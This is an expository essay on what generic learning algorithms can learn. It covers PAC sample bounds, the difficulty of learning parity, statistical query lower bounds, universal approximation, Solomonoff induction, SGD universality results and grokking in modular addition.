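# What generic learning algorithms can learn, and how their inductive biases decide what they do learn

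## What it means for a function to be learnable

Machine learning means getting a computer to acquire a rule from examples instead of from a programmer. To build a spam filter this way, an engineer collects correctly labeled messages and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule that fits them. The rule behind the labels is the target function, a map from inputs to outputs. The algorithm's hypothesis class is the set of functions it could end up with, one for each setting of its parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are numbers called weights, often billions of them. A learner is generic if the same procedure can be used for spam, chess and protein structure.

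The mathematical study of what learning algorithms can learn owes much to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which defined a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. Valiant also required the machine to finish in a polynomial number of steps, which means that the number grows like some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ. From here on, we call a class of functions efficiently learnable if some algorithm reaches high accuracy on it with polynomially many examples and polynomial computing time.

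### Four questions in one

"Can it learn this?" runs together four questions, and a yes to one of them is poor evidence for a yes to the next.

To learn a function, an algorithm first needs a hypothesis class that contains the function or something close to it. For neural networks of adjustable size, this is rarely the obstacle. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, recall that if a computer can evaluate a Boolean function (bits in, one bit out) in T steps, then a network of size on the order of T² can express it. But this doesn't show that the function can be learned, since someone who already knew it could set the network's weights by hand.

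The next requirement is enough data to single out the target from the other candidate functions. The algorithm must also be able to search for and find a good setting of the weights in feasible time. Finding the network that best fits a data set is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. The last issue is selection, because many functions usually fit the same examples and the learner outputs one of them.

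Theorists commonly treat the first three as approximation, estimation and optimisation error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) puts optimisation and selection under a single heading, which is reasonable because one algorithm does both. This section separates them because failed optimisation leaves errors on the training data, whereas bad selection causes errors only on new inputs.

### Parity

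Parity is the clearest example of a function for which these questions have different answers. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones in a chosen set of positions in a bit string is odd, and 0 if it is even. The table gives the parity of all four bits of a four-bit input, with the first two bits down the side and the last two across the top.

| | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
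| **00** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **01** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **11** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **10** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rows and columns are ordered so that neighbouring cells differ in one bit, which produces a chessboard because flipping any bit flips the output. A parity on only the first and third bits would ignore the other two. Each subset of positions gives its own parity, so there are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, and the learner has to work out from labelled examples which subset determines the labels. When the hidden subset has only k positions, with k much smaller than n, the function is called a sparse parity.

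### How many examples are enough

The standard definition of learnability is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which allows for an error rate ε and a failure probability δ. A class of functions is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can use a finite number of independent random examples to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function that errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs from the same distribution. This must hold for every target function in the class and every distribution of inputs. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains the two allowances with a visitor who judges an island's papayas from a sample. Every papaya in the sample might be bad (hence δ), and even a representative sample misses some fine detail (hence ε). The book's definition limits only the number of examples, while Valiant's original also limited computing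 time.

For a finite class H containing |H| functions there is a simple bound. Suppose that the target is in H and that the learner outputs some function in H that makes no mistake on its m training examples. Then it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

To prove the bound, we call a function bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad function gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that at least one of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

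Suppose the class is all 2^100 parities on 100 bits, about 1.27 × 10^30 functions, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The natural logarithm of 2^100 is about 69.3 and that of 1/δ is about 4.6, so the bound is 73.9/0.05, or about 1,480 examples. The bound is small for so large a class because it depends on the class's size only through the logarithm, which Zhao interprets as the length of a description of one member. Each further input bit doubles the number of parities and adds about 14 examples. If the learner knows in advance that only three positions matter, 161,700 candidates remain and 332 examples are enough.

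Parity needs even fewer examples than this figure. When all inputs are equally likely, two different parities disagree on exactly half of them, so each example has a one-half probability of eliminating any given wrong candidate, and 107 examples are enough to eliminate all of them with 99% confidence.

The bound is less useful for very rich classes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that the class of all predictors that can be implemented by a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits is finite and therefore PAC-learnable, but at the same ε and δ the formula gives a sample size of about 14 billion. Comparable bounds for neural networks become vacuous when the weights far outnumber the examples, as Zhao points out. Many such networks still predict new data well, which counting functions cannot explain. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples.

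### Hard to find

So parity is hard to learn because of the search, which the formula leaves out, and not because of a lack of data. A learner that tried the 2^100 candidates one by one, at a billion a second, would need around 40 trillion years. It also can't easily improve a candidate step by step, because every wrong candidate agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs, no better than a coin toss. If the hidden subset has 50 positions, this is true even of a candidate that has 49 of them right and nothing else wrong.

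Yet Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving simultaneous equations, can find the subset quickly. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns are the 100 yes-or-no facts about which positions belong to the subset. Solving such a system takes roughly a million bit operations. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, contrasts this with learners limited to statistical queries (requests for averages over the data, answered only to within a stated tolerance), which provably cannot learn parity efficiently. Whether parity is hard to learn therefore depends on the kind of learner.

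Elimination stops working when labels are noisy. Suppose that a random quarter of them are wrong. Elimination adds examples together, and the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + (½)^(s+1), which for 50 labels is indistinguishable from chance in practice. With a number of examples proportional to n, the true parity still fits best, but the algorithm that Blum and colleagues give for finding it needs time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is faster than trying every parity but still far from polynomial.

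Some functions probably can't be learned by any feasible algorithm. Valiant observed that a good cipher with its key fixed is easy to compute, but that if the cipher is secure, no feasible algorithm can learn to imitate it, even from inputs the algorithm chooses. This argument relies on the widely held but unproven conjecture that secure ciphers exist.

### Three ways of searching

Full-batch gradient descent starts from some initial weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), averages it over all the data, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Abbe and Sandon's idealised version averages over the whole distribution of inputs. They describe each step as checking how well the current function and slightly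 altered versions of it correlate with the target, then shifting towards higher correlation. If none of these functions correlates noticeably with the target, as tends to happen with parity, the step makes no useful progress towards it.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same step using the gradient of one example or a few. Each step takes far less computation but is much noisier. In one respect SGD is stronger than the full-batch method, because a single example's gradient can carry exact information about that example, of the kind that Gaussian elimination exploits, and averaging over a large batch loses this information. Practitioners mostly use batches of intermediate size, so results about either extreme should be applied to real training runs with some care.

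Mutate-and-select learning uses no gradient. It starts with one candidate or a population of them, makes random changes, scores the results on the task, and keeps the better scorers for the next round. Biological evolution works this way, as do the evolutionary algorithms modeled on it. Only the score guides the search, and it is usually a total over many trials. When the target is a parity of many bits, a mutation that corrects one of several wrong positions doesn't change the expected score, so selection doesn't favor it.

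### Degree and average sensitivity

Parity is an extreme case, and two measures place other functions on the scale that it tops. Both are easiest to state with bits written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, because a parity is then simply the product of its chosen bits. As O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows, every Boolean function has exactly one expansion as a weighted sum of parities. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, is

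½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term of its expansion. Majority on three bits has degree 3, a function that copies one input bit has degree 1, and a parity on k bits has degree k. Degree depends on the arithmetic used. Modulo 2, a parity is a sum of bits and has degree 1, which is why Gaussian elimination works on it.

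Average sensitivity is the average, over all inputs, of the number of bits whose single flip changes the output. In majority on three bits, flipping a bit changes the output only when the other two disagree, which is half the time, so the average sensitivity is 3 × ½ = 1.5. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) gives a value of 3 for parity on three bits, and no function of three bits can have a higher one. The gap widens with more bits. On 101 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity. If each of those 101 bits flips independently with probability 0.001, the majority vote changes at most about 0.8% of the time and the parity about 9%.

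A function can have high degree but low sensitivity. The function that outputs 1 only if ten bits are all 1 has degree 10, but its average sensitivity is about 0.02, because on most inputs flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. A learner that always answered 0 would be right on 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs. Parity is hard to learn because its whole expansion is one high-degree term, with no low-degree part that a learner could fit to do better than guessing.

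### Which function comes out

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the term for a restriction of the hypothesis class, which is its crudest form, but a preference among functions within the class also counts.

Suppose a learner has four examples on three bits: 000 gives 0, 001 gives 0, 110 gives 1 and 111 gives 1. The rules "copy the first bit", "copy the second bit" and "take the majority" all fit them. On the input 100, the first rule gives 1 and the other two give 0, and the examples don't determine which is right. Four of the eight inputs are missing, so 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions fit. If all 16 were equally likely to be the target, no learner could do better on average than random guessing on the missing inputs. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner does better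 only if its bias suits the problem. One candidate is simplicity bias, a preference for functions with short descriptions.

More data may not help. If the training distribution contains only those four inputs, a million examples still leave the same sixteen functions consistent with the data, and the PAC guarantee holds for each. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductory material on AI safety, gives a continuous version of the problem. Someone logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines indefinitely. Between the data points, the fit can be as good as one likes. Beyond them, the curve rises or falls forever, but real energy goes up and down with the day, and no finite amount of data will make this method continue a periodic pattern.

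Three views of generic learners start from this common ground. The first is that they are close to universal. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD, on a network with a suitably constructed starting point, can match any efficient learning algorithm, and supporters of this view also cite the range of skills that trained networks already have. The second is that most functions are out of reach, including some as simple to state as parity, at least for learners that work from averages. The third is that inductive bias matters more than either claim, because a learner that could represent almost anything still outputs one particular function. People on all sides accept the theorems, but they disagree about how much we can learn about ordinary training from a specially constructed starting point, whether the skills anyone wants from a learner resemble parity or something much easier, and whether breaking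 a task into intermediate steps makes functions like parity learnable. They also disagree about how well anyone can predict which function training will produce, and so how a trained model will behave on inputs unlike its training data.

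## The case that generic learners can acquire nearly any function

Supporters of the view that generic learners are close to universal claim that a generic learner can acquire whatever any efficient learner can acquire from examples. This would exclude secure ciphers, if they exist, because they defeat all feasible learners. The argument has four steps: a suitable network exists, an ideal learner would find the right rule, SGD can in principle match every efficient algorithm, and ordinary training appears to do something similar on real problems. The first three rest on theorems. The fourth, which matters most in practice, is a hypothesis with some good evidence behind it.

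### A network for every function

The oldest result concerns networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one row of units between the inputs and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the n inputs, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed activation function σ. The network outputs a weighted sum of the results:

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N).

Here y_j holds the input weights of unit j, θ_j is its constant, and α_j is its weight in the output. Cybenko (1989) proved the universal approximation theorem in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. Let σ be any continuous function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. Then for every continuous function f on the unit cube (all inputs between 0 and 1) and every tolerance ε > 0, some G of this form stays within ε of f at every point of the cube.

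With one input, it is easy to see why. A unit with very large weights is nearly a step from 0 to 1. Subtracting one step from another leaves a bar, and enough narrow bars can approximate any continuous curve. Cybenko proves the case of n inputs by contradiction. Suppose some continuous function could not be approximated. Then, by standard theorems of functional analysis, there would be a nonzero signed measure, which assigns positive and negative values to regions of the cube, against which every unit integrates to zero. As a unit's weights are scaled up, it approaches a function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the measure would have to be zero on the part of the cube on either side of any plane. Cybenko uses Fourier analysis to show that only the zero measure has this property, which contradicts the measure being nonzero.

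The argument proves that a suitable network exists when there is no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. It does not construct that network or give a method for finding one from examples.

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the theorem to any activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. He concluded that the layered architecture, rather than the choice of activation function, gives networks the potential to be "universal learning machines". That phrase goes too far, because his theorems cover only what the networks can approximate, not what they can learn through training. Polynomial activation functions are the real exception. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree d, a network of this kind can output only polynomials of degree at most d, however many units it has.

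The number of units can also be impractically large. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989) considered methods that approximate all functions of d variables with smoothness r to within ε, and whose parameters depend continuously on the target. They showed that the number of parameters such a method needs grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/r). For ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ignoring constant factors, that means 10⁵ parameters for ten inputs and 10⁵⁰ for a hundred, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. If the functions people want from networks were arbitrary smooth functions, no network of practical size could represent them.

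Supporters of universality therefore rely more on a bound that Abbe and Sandon cite for Boolean functions: a function that can be computed in T steps can also be computed by a network of size on the order of T². The parity of 100 bits takes about 100 steps, so a network of size on the order of 10,000 is enough, whereas a table of all its values would have 2^100 rows. Functions with fast programs thus have small networks, which leaves the question of whether a learner can find them.

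### An ideal learner that nobody can run

With unlimited computing time, a single learner could find any computable pattern. Ray Solomonoff described such a learner in the 1960s. It predicts the next bit of a sequence, and most other learning problems can be put in this form by encoding their data as bits.

Before looking at the data, we choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. We give every program of length L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. For a string x of bits seen so far, let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. One program prints 01 forever, and another prints 01 five times and then only ones. If the second program is 15 bits longer, it gets about 1/33,000 of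 the weight of the first. This is a pure simplicity bias, with program length as the measure of description length.

If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, this method, known as Solomonoff induction, favours the wrong bit at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence runs. The same holds for a program of any length L. The program always remains consistent with the data, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−L). M starts at no more than 1, and each new bit multiplies it by the probability that the method had just given to that bit. When the method favours the wrong bit, it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so M at least halves, which can happen at most L times.

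For random processes, the length of the shortest program that describes the process similarly limits the expected total error. A stream of random inputs labelled by a hidden parity is one such process. Specifying which of 100 positions the parity uses takes 100 bits plus a fixed overhead, so a high-degree parity is no harder for this learner than any other function with a description of that length.

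On any sequence, the total loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the predictor's length and not on the data. This guarantee doesn't require the data to come from a short program. Some other defences of Solomonoff induction do rely on that assumption, which makes them circular, since a preference for short programs will naturally do well on such data. The constant can be large, though, and it changes with the choice of universal computer.

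Nobody can run the method exactly, because computing M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach M(x) from below, but nobody can tell how close they are.

No predictor that runs on a computer can have the same guarantee. For any such predictor, a program can simulate it and print the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong. That sequence is computable, so the guarantee would have to cover it. Time-limited versions of the method do run, but they take exponential time because there are up to 2^L programs of length L to try.

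### SGD as a universal learner

Abbe and Sandon's theorem deals with computing time, which Solomonoff's ideal leaves out. Suppose a target function, for instance a parity, is drawn at random from some distribution, and some algorithm can predict the labels of fresh inputs with accuracy α using polynomially many examples and polynomial time. Abbe and Sandon prove that there is then a network of polynomial size on which SGD, taking one example per step, reaches accuracy α minus a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The network's starting weights do not depend on which function was drawn. With t training examples, the result still holds if every weight is perturbed at every step by up to 1/(n²t).

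The proof constructs a network that carries out a given learning algorithm. An algorithm that works through examples in turn keeps some bits in memory and uses each example to update them. At the end, it computes a prediction from the memory and a new input. If the algorithm is efficient, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute both the memory updates and the prediction. The network has to reproduce these circuits and the memory, with SGD as the only process that changes its weights.

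Training must leave the gates unchanged. Abbe and Sandon use an activation function that equals x³ between −1 and 1, 2 above 3/2, and −2 below −3/2. An output of 2 stands for true and −2 for false. An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, so its total is 2 if both inputs are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The activation function is constant around each of these totals, so a small change in a weight doesn't affect the output. The gradient for the gate's weights is therefore exactly zero, and SGD never alters them.

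Memory requires weights that SGD changes only when the network's circuits trigger a change. Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight, which influences the output along a pair of paths that the circuits can open or close. While both paths are closed, the gradient for that weight is zero and the bit does not change. If the circuits open a path and the network's output is wrong, the gradient is no longer zero. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that a single step then flips the sign of every weight on the path, including the one that holds the bit.

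When the output is right, the loss is already at its minimum and no weight changes, so the network can't record the example. To get around this, the network's circuits guess the label, using one of two extra inputs that receive random bits. They prepare to store the input together with the guess, and make the network output the opposite of the guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the resulting step of SGD stores the example with its correct label. Otherwise, the output is right and nothing changes. About half the examples aren't stored, but those that are still form a fair sample, because the guess is independent of the input.

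For parity over n bits, the memory has room for n inputs with their labels, which takes n(n + 1) bits, plus a small counter. When a new input arrives, the circuits check whether it is a sum, modulo 2, of inputs already in memory. For example, 101 is the sum of 110 and 011, so if their stored labels are 1 and 0, the label of 101 must be 1, and the network outputs 1. If the input is not a sum of stored inputs, the circuits try to store it. After about 2n examples, the memory holds enough to label every possible input. For 100-bit inputs, that takes 10,100 bits of memory for examples and about 200 training examples. In effect, the network carries out Gaussian elimination one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon also prove that full-batch gradient descent with a little noise fails on parity from any starting point.

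An obvious objection is that the network contained the learner from the start, because its initial weights encode a hand-written elimination procedure and SGD only operates the memory. People have also built adding machines out of dominoes, which doesn't show that dominoes are inherently suited to arithmetic.

This complaint can be partly answered. The starting weights contain a way of learning, which every learner needs, but not the thing to be learned. The network also doesn't have to be designed for one class of functions. Abbe and Sandon point out that for any fixed c, it could run a meta-algorithm that learns whatever is learnable with n^c examples and n^c time per example. Such a meta-algorithm could run many short learning programs in parallel under a time limit and keep the one that best predicts held-out examples. This procedure resembles a restricted form of Solomonoff induction,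 and SGD could carry it out.

Abbe and Sandon more or less accept the rest of the complaint. They call their choices "in many ways unreasonable" because nobody uses this activation function, the learning rate is so high that training keeps overshooting the minima, and running the algorithm directly would take much less computation. They sketch, without a proof, how more normal settings might work. They reply that negative results about deep learning still need further constraints. For example, the claim that SGD on neural networks cannot learn parity is false unless it includes a condition on the starting weights, the batch size, the noise or the number of weights that may change per step.

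This is correct, but it supports universality less strongly than the theorem's headline suggests. Practitioners who train a network from scratch start from random weights. Abbe and Sandon treat that case separately, and they conjecture that some functions cannot be learned from a random start, even without added noise.

### Does ordinary training find programs?

Whether training from random weights finds anything like an algorithm is partly an empirical matter. Many researchers at the leading AI laboratories think that it does, as do many in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network carries out. On their hypothesis, deep learning works because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, which means that it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program, in this sense, is a solution composed of simple pieces that each depend on only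 a few inputs, like the gates of a circuit. (Computer scientists have long used "program synthesis" for something else, the search for programs with tools such as logical solvers. The hypothesis is closer to a workable approximation of Solomonoff induction.)

The best evidence comes from addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, when the training loss was already close to its minimum, accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues (2022) had discovered this kind of delayed jump and named it grokking.

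Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the final weights compute. The network places each number a on several circles, by storing cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a handful of whole numbers k. Its middle layers multiply and combine these values according to identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,

which turn the positions of a and b into the position of their sum. To answer, the network scores each candidate c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its values of k. At the correct c every cosine equals 1. With a single k, some wrong candidate would score 0.998, uncomfortably close. But different values of k have different near misses, so with several of them the correct answer stands clear. Deleting parts of the network and watching what breaks confirms that it relies on these pieces.

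The circles are absent while the network memorises, and they form as it begins to succeed on unseen pairs. The training data included nothing about trigonometry, and the trigonometric method fits that data no better than the memorised answers did. Researchers think the network probably switched methods because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the compact method over a table of stored answers. It is unclear how far this explanation applies to other networks.

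Larger networks show traces of the same thing. Olah and colleagues (2020) found a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on more than a million photographs, that responds to cars and gets its input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors near its input to recognize many kinds of object, much as a program reuses a subroutine.

There is also an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Approximating an arbitrary function of a million inputs would take an impractically large network, but networks of practical size do classify images with a million pixels, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Theorists have found families of functions that deep networks can represent with polynomially many parameters but shallow networks only with exponentially many. These tend to be functions that a computer would evaluate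 in steps, each using the result of the last. That fits the hypothesis, although theorists chose many of these functions because they made the proofs easier, not because anyone needs to learn them.

Advocates of the hypothesis generally admit that clean results like the one for modular addition are rare, and that in most networks a single unit responds to several unrelated things. They defend the hypothesis by analogy with a microprocessor that ran Atari games. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the microprocessor and failed to understand it, although it was certainly executing programs. The analogy shows that disorder among units is compatible with order at some other level, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any disorder could then be a program in an unfamiliar notation.

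A more basic problem is that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. As the weights move gradually from a setting that implements one algorithm to a setting that implements another, the network's behaviour changes smoothly, with no natural point at which one program becomes the other. Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish the programs either, since a lookup table and the trigonometric method agree on all 12,769 pairs. It is also unclear how a method that follows the local slope could find short programs in a reasonable time, when even the fastest known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time. One sceptic who broadly accepts the hypothesis expects networks to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest, with the odd couplings and fragility of evolved systems.

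The modular-addition network is weaker evidence of universality than it looks, because its success gives little reason to expect success on parity. Parity is also a modular sum, but the learner has to discover which bits to add. The network of Nanda and colleagues had two numbers to add, both always relevant, and trained on nearly a third of all possible inputs. A learner trying to find a hidden parity on 100 bits trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

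### The record on tasks that people care about

Supporters of universality can also cite the history of AI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around researchers' knowledge of a field. This happened in game playing, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, engineers spent years designing features by hand, such as SIFT and HOG, and left only the final classification to a learning algorithm. Networks that learned features from raw pixels then outperformed those systems.

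Sutton's pattern is good evidence that human knowledge of a domain is less necessary than experts had supposed. But this evidence comes from comparing methods, and a general method can beat a handcrafted one on every task people try and still be unable to learn parity.

AlphaGo, which reached top human level at Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, extended the pattern to problems that experts had expected to take longer to solve. Each was designed for its own problem, so they show what a family of methods can learn more than what any one learner can. General-purpose language models are better evidence of a single learner's range. One trained model can write software, solve competition mathematics problems and hold a conversation, although most of its training consisted of predicting the next piece of text and nobody specified these skills in the loss function.

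Benchmark scores for such models can refute the claim that networks cannot learn a certain task, if a trained network does that task well on fresh problems. But they cannot establish that generic learners acquire nearly any function, if "nearly any" refers to a share of all functions. There are 2^1024 Boolean functions on just ten bits, and benchmark tasks are nothing like a random sample of possible functions. People build benchmarks from problems that people can solve or at least check, which heavily favours functions with short programs and useful intermediate steps. A supporter can reasonably reply that these are the only functions worth learning, but the claim is then about the tasks people set as well as about the learners.

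A high score also doesn't show how a system arrived at its answers. Test problems may closely resemble something in the training data, in which case the score overstates how well the model would do on other problems. The system may also rely on tools. For example, a language model that can write and run code could recover a hidden parity on 100 bits by programming Gaussian elimination, a standard textbook method. The system as a whole would then have acquired a function that gradient descent might never find from the same examples, starting from random weights.

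## The case that most functions are out of reach

If "nearly any function" means a large share of all possible functions, a short counting argument proves that no learner can learn that many from samples of their values. The functions that learners miss for this reason are mostly patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. But some functions with short descriptions are also out of reach. Learners that work from averages over the data, as full-batch gradient descent does, fail on parity, and every efficient learner fails on functions built from ciphers, provided that the ciphers are secure.

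### Counting the functions that fit

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for learning concerns errors on inputs outside the training data. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), he showed that for any two learning algorithms A and B, loosely speaking, A outperforms B on these inputs for as many target functions as B outperforms A. If all target functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same expected accuracy on new inputs, which is 50% for functions with two possible outputs.

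There are 2^7 = 128 possible seven-bit inputs, and a Boolean function gives each one a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. If a learner sees the correct labels of 64 inputs, the other 64 could still have any labels, so 2^64 functions fit what it has seen, about 1.8 × 10^19. On any unseen input, exactly half of these functions give a 1 and half give a 0, so the learner's prediction is right for half of them. Averaged over the functions that fit, every learner's accuracy on the unseen inputs is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing.

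The count fixes the full distribution of a learner's scores, as well as their average. Once the learner has made its 64 predictions, one of the functions that fit the training data agrees with all of them, 64 agree with all but one, and so on, in the same proportions as heads in 64 coin tosses. Every learner therefore gets at least 48 of the 64 unseen inputs right on about one in 26,000 of these functions. A cleverer method can only change which functions those are. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the same fact with a picture in which each classifier's performance is a curve over all possible problems. The curves have different shapes but the same area under them.

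*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the theorem to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning methods. A scientist hides part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that makes the fewest errors on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that makes the most errors. Both procedures turn data into predictions, so the theorem covers both, and across all possible functions anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it.

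The theorem covers only inputs that the learner hasn't seen. A learner that memorised its 64 labels and guessed elsewhere would be right on 75% of all 128 inputs. But the share of inputs a learner can memorise shrinks fast as inputs get longer. On 100-bit inputs, a billion examples cover less than one part in 10^21 of the possibilities. The theorem also depends on how we score errors. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that algorithms do differ on average under squared error. A learner that answers ½ on every unseen input has a squared error of ¼ each time, while one that always answers 0 or 1 averages ½.

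Few of the 2^128 functions have any pattern. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of at most 100 bits, so fewer than one function in 134 million has a description that short. A typical function has no description shorter than its table, and the only way to learn it is to see every entry. Parity is an exception because it has a short description.

### Learning from averages

The argument against parity uses the statistical query model, introduced by Michael Kearns, in which the learner never sees an individual example. Instead, the learner submits a query, which is a function q(x, y) of an input and its label that takes values between −1 and 1. An oracle returns a number within a tolerance τ of the average of q over the data. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, stresses that the oracle may return any number in that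 range, so the learner has to cope with the least helpful one.

Kearns wanted a way to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and noise flips a random quarter of them. The average of the label times any function of the input then halves, and the learner can correct for this by doubling it. Kearns showed that a correction of this kind turns any statistical query algorithm into one that tolerates random label noise at any rate below one half.

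The model covers much of practical machine learning, because a full-batch gradient is a list of averages, one for each weight. A learner with real examples can answer its own queries by averaging over a sample. For τ = 0.001, about ten million examples are enough for 99% confidence in one answer.

To see why this kind of access fails on parity, we again write bits as +1 and −1, so that a parity is the product of its chosen bits. Multiplying two different parities gives a third parity, on the positions that belong to exactly one of them. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ is x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1. When all inputs are equally likely, any parity on at least one bit averages to zero, so two different parities are uncorrelated.

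A correlational query asks for the average of y·g(x), where the learner picks a function g with values between −1 and 1. If the labels come from a hidden parity, the exact answer is that parity's weight when g is written as a weighted sum of parities. By Parseval's identity, a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared weights add up to the average of g², which is at most 1. If K parities have weights of at least τ in absolute value, then Kτ² ≤ 1, so K is at most 1/τ². For every other parity, the oracle can answer 0 and stay within its tolerance τ.

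Zhao offers this calculation only as intuition for the full lower bound, because a statistical query may use the label in other ways. With labels of ±1, however, the calculation extends easily to every query. Any query q(x, y) can be written as a(x) + y·b(x), where a(x) is half the sum of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) does not depend on the hidden parity, so only the correlational term, y·b(x), can reveal anything about the parity.

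With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, one query can detect at most a million of the roughly 1.27 × 10^30 candidate parities. Nearly all the answers carry no information, so the learner cannot use them to choose better queries. In the worst case it needs about 10^24 queries, which would take 40 million years at a billion a second. If the hidden parity is chosen at random, a learner that makes a billion queries has less than one chance in 10^15 of detecting it.

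The same limit applies to rough approximations. The learner's final prediction rule is also a function with values between −1 and 1, so it can be right more than 50.05% of the time for at most a million of the parities.

The difficulty depends on how many bits the parity uses. There are only 161,700 parities on 3 of 100 bits, fewer than a single query can cover at this tolerance, so the argument doesn't show that these are hard to learn. There are 1.7 × 10^13 parities on 10 bits, which raises the worst case to at least 17 million queries. The number of candidates grows only polynomially with n for any fixed number of hidden bits, but faster than any polynomial if the number of hidden bits keeps growing with n.

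The same reasoning extends to other classes of functions. As Feldman recounts, Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994) defined the statistical query dimension of a class, roughly the largest number of nearly uncorrelated functions in it. They showed that this number governs how many queries a learner needs to do noticeably better than guessing. For parities on n bits, the dimension is 2ⁿ.

A low dimension does not guarantee high accuracy, though. Monotone functions, in which changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, are one example. A learner can beat chance on them with polynomially many queries, but it needs exponentially many examples to reach high accuracy, even if it sees every example in full.

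### A bound for gradient descent

An oracle that always gives the least helpful answer has no counterpart in real training. Abbe and Sandon therefore replace it with ordinary random noise, added to the weights at every step. They also ask how training does on a typical function from a class, where the older results ask about the worst one. For any network and any starting weights, they prove that

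error ≥ ½ − (JF/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

The error is the probability that the trained network mislabels a fresh input when the target is drawn at random from the class. The batch size m is the number of fresh examples used to compute each gradient, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

CP, or cross-predictability, measures how well one random function from the class predicts another. To compute it, we draw two functions independently, average the product of their values over all inputs, square the result, and average over all pairs of functions. JF, or junk flow, is what we get if we run the same training on coin tosses instead of real labels, multiply the learning rate by the length of the average gradient at each step, and add up these products over the whole run. It depends on the network and its settings but not on the target.

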